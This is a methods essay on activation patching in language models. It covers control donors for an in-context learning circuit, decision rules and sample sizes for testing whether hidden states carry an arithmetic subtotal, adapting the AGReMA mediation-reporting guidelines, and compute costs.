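A control donor is a source run that should produce a known result if the researcher's explanation is right. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses one called a shuffled donor, a source prompt that follows the same rule as the target prompt but with different words. Each prompt contains three-word patterns in which the third word repeats the first, and the model has to complete a new one. The researcher patches certain attention heads from a run with ten examples into a run with one.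 The table compares the shuffled donor with a matched donor, which shares words with the target prompt, and with patches to randomly chosen heads that had shown no role in the task.

| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

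In Llama, the patch worked equally well with different words, so these heads seem to carry the rule rather than a particular answer. In Gemma and Qwen, the shuffled donor gave only 69% and 52% of the improvement, so part of what the heads carry depends on the words.

The study reports no shuffled-donor results for the later heads that retrieve the answer, although these are the most likely to transfer it. Patching them alone raised Gemma's accuracy to 67%. According to the study, pure answer transfer would have raised it to 99%, the model's accuracy with ten examples. The gap is weak evidence against pure answer transfer, because a few heads might transfer the answer too weakly to determine the output every time.

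In the subtotal study, the control donor is (8 − 1) × 6, which has the same subtotal as the target but different numbers and a different sign. If the states carry only the subtotal, the output should stay at 42. A change to 60 or 36 would suggest copied numbers, and an answer that no account predicts would suggest damage from the patch. However, the output would also stay at 42 if the states held both numbers and the sign without combining them. Distinguishing that case from one where the states hold the subtotal requires a copy-controlled clamp.

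Random positions are a poor control here because everything before the first number is identical in both runs, so replacing those states changes nothing and the control would pass automatically. Random heads are a good control for a follow-up study of individual heads.

### Fixing the decision rule

Shalev Merin's test of carried sub-answers provides a model for the decision rule. After a pilot with 300 pairs of each type, the main test used 1,000 new pairs of each type and thresholds set in advance:

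- The sub-answer counted as held if the predicted output appeared in at least 10% of pairs and the confidence interval excluded zero.
- It counted as not held if the upper end of the interval was below 2%.
- Anything in between was unclear.
- Neither verdict counted unless replacing an operand's own token gave the predicted output in at least 30% of pairs.

The reverse patch can replace the last condition. In that run, the only states before the equals sign that still reflect the source's numbers are those at the numbers and sign. If the answer stays at 24, the information needed to produce it must be able to reach the last token directly from those states.

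A threshold of 10% of the pairs is enough to show that the model sometimes uses the states, but a claim about its usual method should require more than half. A fixed threshold for the share of the total effect is less suitable. Mechanistic Validity's *Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)* describes a component as a strong mediator if its indirect effect is more than 70% of the total, and as mostly bypassed if it is less than 30%. In the earlier model Y = M + B + 2MB, the same component would be a strong mediator under noising, where it scores 75%, and mostly bypassed under denoising, where it scores 25%.

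The number of pairs limits which verdicts are possible. If the predicted output never appears in n independent pairs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. With 100 pairs this limit is 3%, so meeting the 2% threshold takes at least 150 pairs, even if the predicted output never appears. The pairs are also not fully independent. With digits from 1 to 9, a positive subtotal and a multiplier of at least 2, there are only 936 problems, and each appears in many pairs. The researcher should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling groups of related pairs.

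### What each result permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The early patch gives 24 and the same-subtotal patch leaves 42 | By the multiplication sign, the states carry either the subtotal or all of its parts, and the model can use them. |
| In addition, the reverse patch changes the source's answer to 42 | The model depends on the states between y and the equals sign, and the operands' own tokens are not enough without them. |
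| The early patch gives 24, but the reverse patch leaves the source's answer at 24 | The states are enough to set the answer, but the model also has another route. It may not normally rely on them. |
| The early patch gives 60, 54 or another partial result | The states carry copies of some parts of the problem. This is not evidence of a subtotal. |
| The early patch fails, but the full patch gives 24 | The multiplier's token matters. It may hold the subtotal, its parts or the finished answer. |
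| The full patch leaves 42 and the reverse patch leaves 24 | The last token gets what it needs from the tokens of x, the sign and y. |
| The full patch leaves 42, but the reverse patch changes the source's answer | The states supply something necessary but not sufficient. |
| The same-subtotal patch often changes the answer | Copied numbers or damage may explain the other results, so no claim about the subtotal is justified. |

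If the last token gets its information directly from the operands' tokens, the model might form the subtotal at the last token or recall a memorised answer for those three numbers. It might also have formed the subtotal at y's token, which none of these patches replaces. A follow-up could patch that token between problems with the same y, such as (8 + 2) × 6 and (5 + 2) × 6. In Shalev Merin's two-step problems, such patches gave the predicted answer in only 6–7% of pairs, and a copy of the first number could have had the same effect.

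### Reporting the study

AGReMA has 25 items for papers that are mainly about mediation and a nine-item short form for papers where mediation is secondary. *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) presents it as an aid to reflection rather than a requirement for every paper. Much of AGReMA applies to patching with little change.

| AGReMA topic | In a patching study |
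|---|---|
| Objectives and effects of interest | Applies directly. Give the formula, since "indirect effect" can mean the PIE or the NIE. |
| Registration | Applies directly. |
| Participants and sample size | Applies to prompt pairs, including how many the researcher excluded because the model answered wrongly. |
| Assumed causal model | The architecture fixes the links between states, but the researcher still has to propose variables such as the subtotal. |
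| Confounding | Largely solved by setting the state directly. The harder question is what else the state contains. |
| Measurement | Applies to the model version, tokeniser, positions, layers and metric. |
| Uncertainty | Applies to averages over prompts. A deterministic run has no sampling error of its own. |
| Missing data, blinding and consent | Rarely relevant. |
| Data and code | Applies directly, usually without the privacy problems of medical data. |

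Registering a plan may be the most valuable of these for patching, because a researcher can try hundreds of sites in an afternoon and report the best one. Lee and colleagues ask authors who have not registered a plan to state that their analysis is exploratory.

Patching studies also avoid a common weakness of medical studies, because the order of a network's layers and tokens is always known. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* cites a review which found that more than half of mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, which leaves their order unclear. But another review found that fewer than 15% of studies gave a conceptual reason to expect the proposed pathway, and a patching study can easily have the same fault.

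### What the study costs

The plan needs seven short runs per pair, including an unpatched run of the control donor, so 1,000 pairs take about 7,000 runs. One person can do this, since the experiments with control donors described above ran on a laptop for the 2-billion-parameter model and on a single GPU for the larger two. Testing each of the three positions separately at every layer of a 28-layer model would add 84 runs per pair, so it makes sense to do that only in the pilot.

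Finding which combination of heads is responsible takes far more compute. Even the 208 attention heads of Gemma 2 2B form almost 1.5 million groups of three. Whole-state patches avoid this search by replacing the outputs of all heads at a position at once, but they cannot show which heads matter.

Even a search over single heads can turn up high scores by chance. To guard against this, the rule-following study randomly flipped the sign of each prompt pair's scores 5,000 times and recorded the highest average score of any head each time. It counted a head as significant only if the head's real average exceeded 95% of those maximums.

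A small study can still support a useful positive claim. If the early patch gave the predicted answer in 90 of 100 independent pairs, the true rate on similar problems would probably be above 80%. Those pairs could not show that the model never carries a subtotal, or that the result holds for larger numbers, other wordings or other models.
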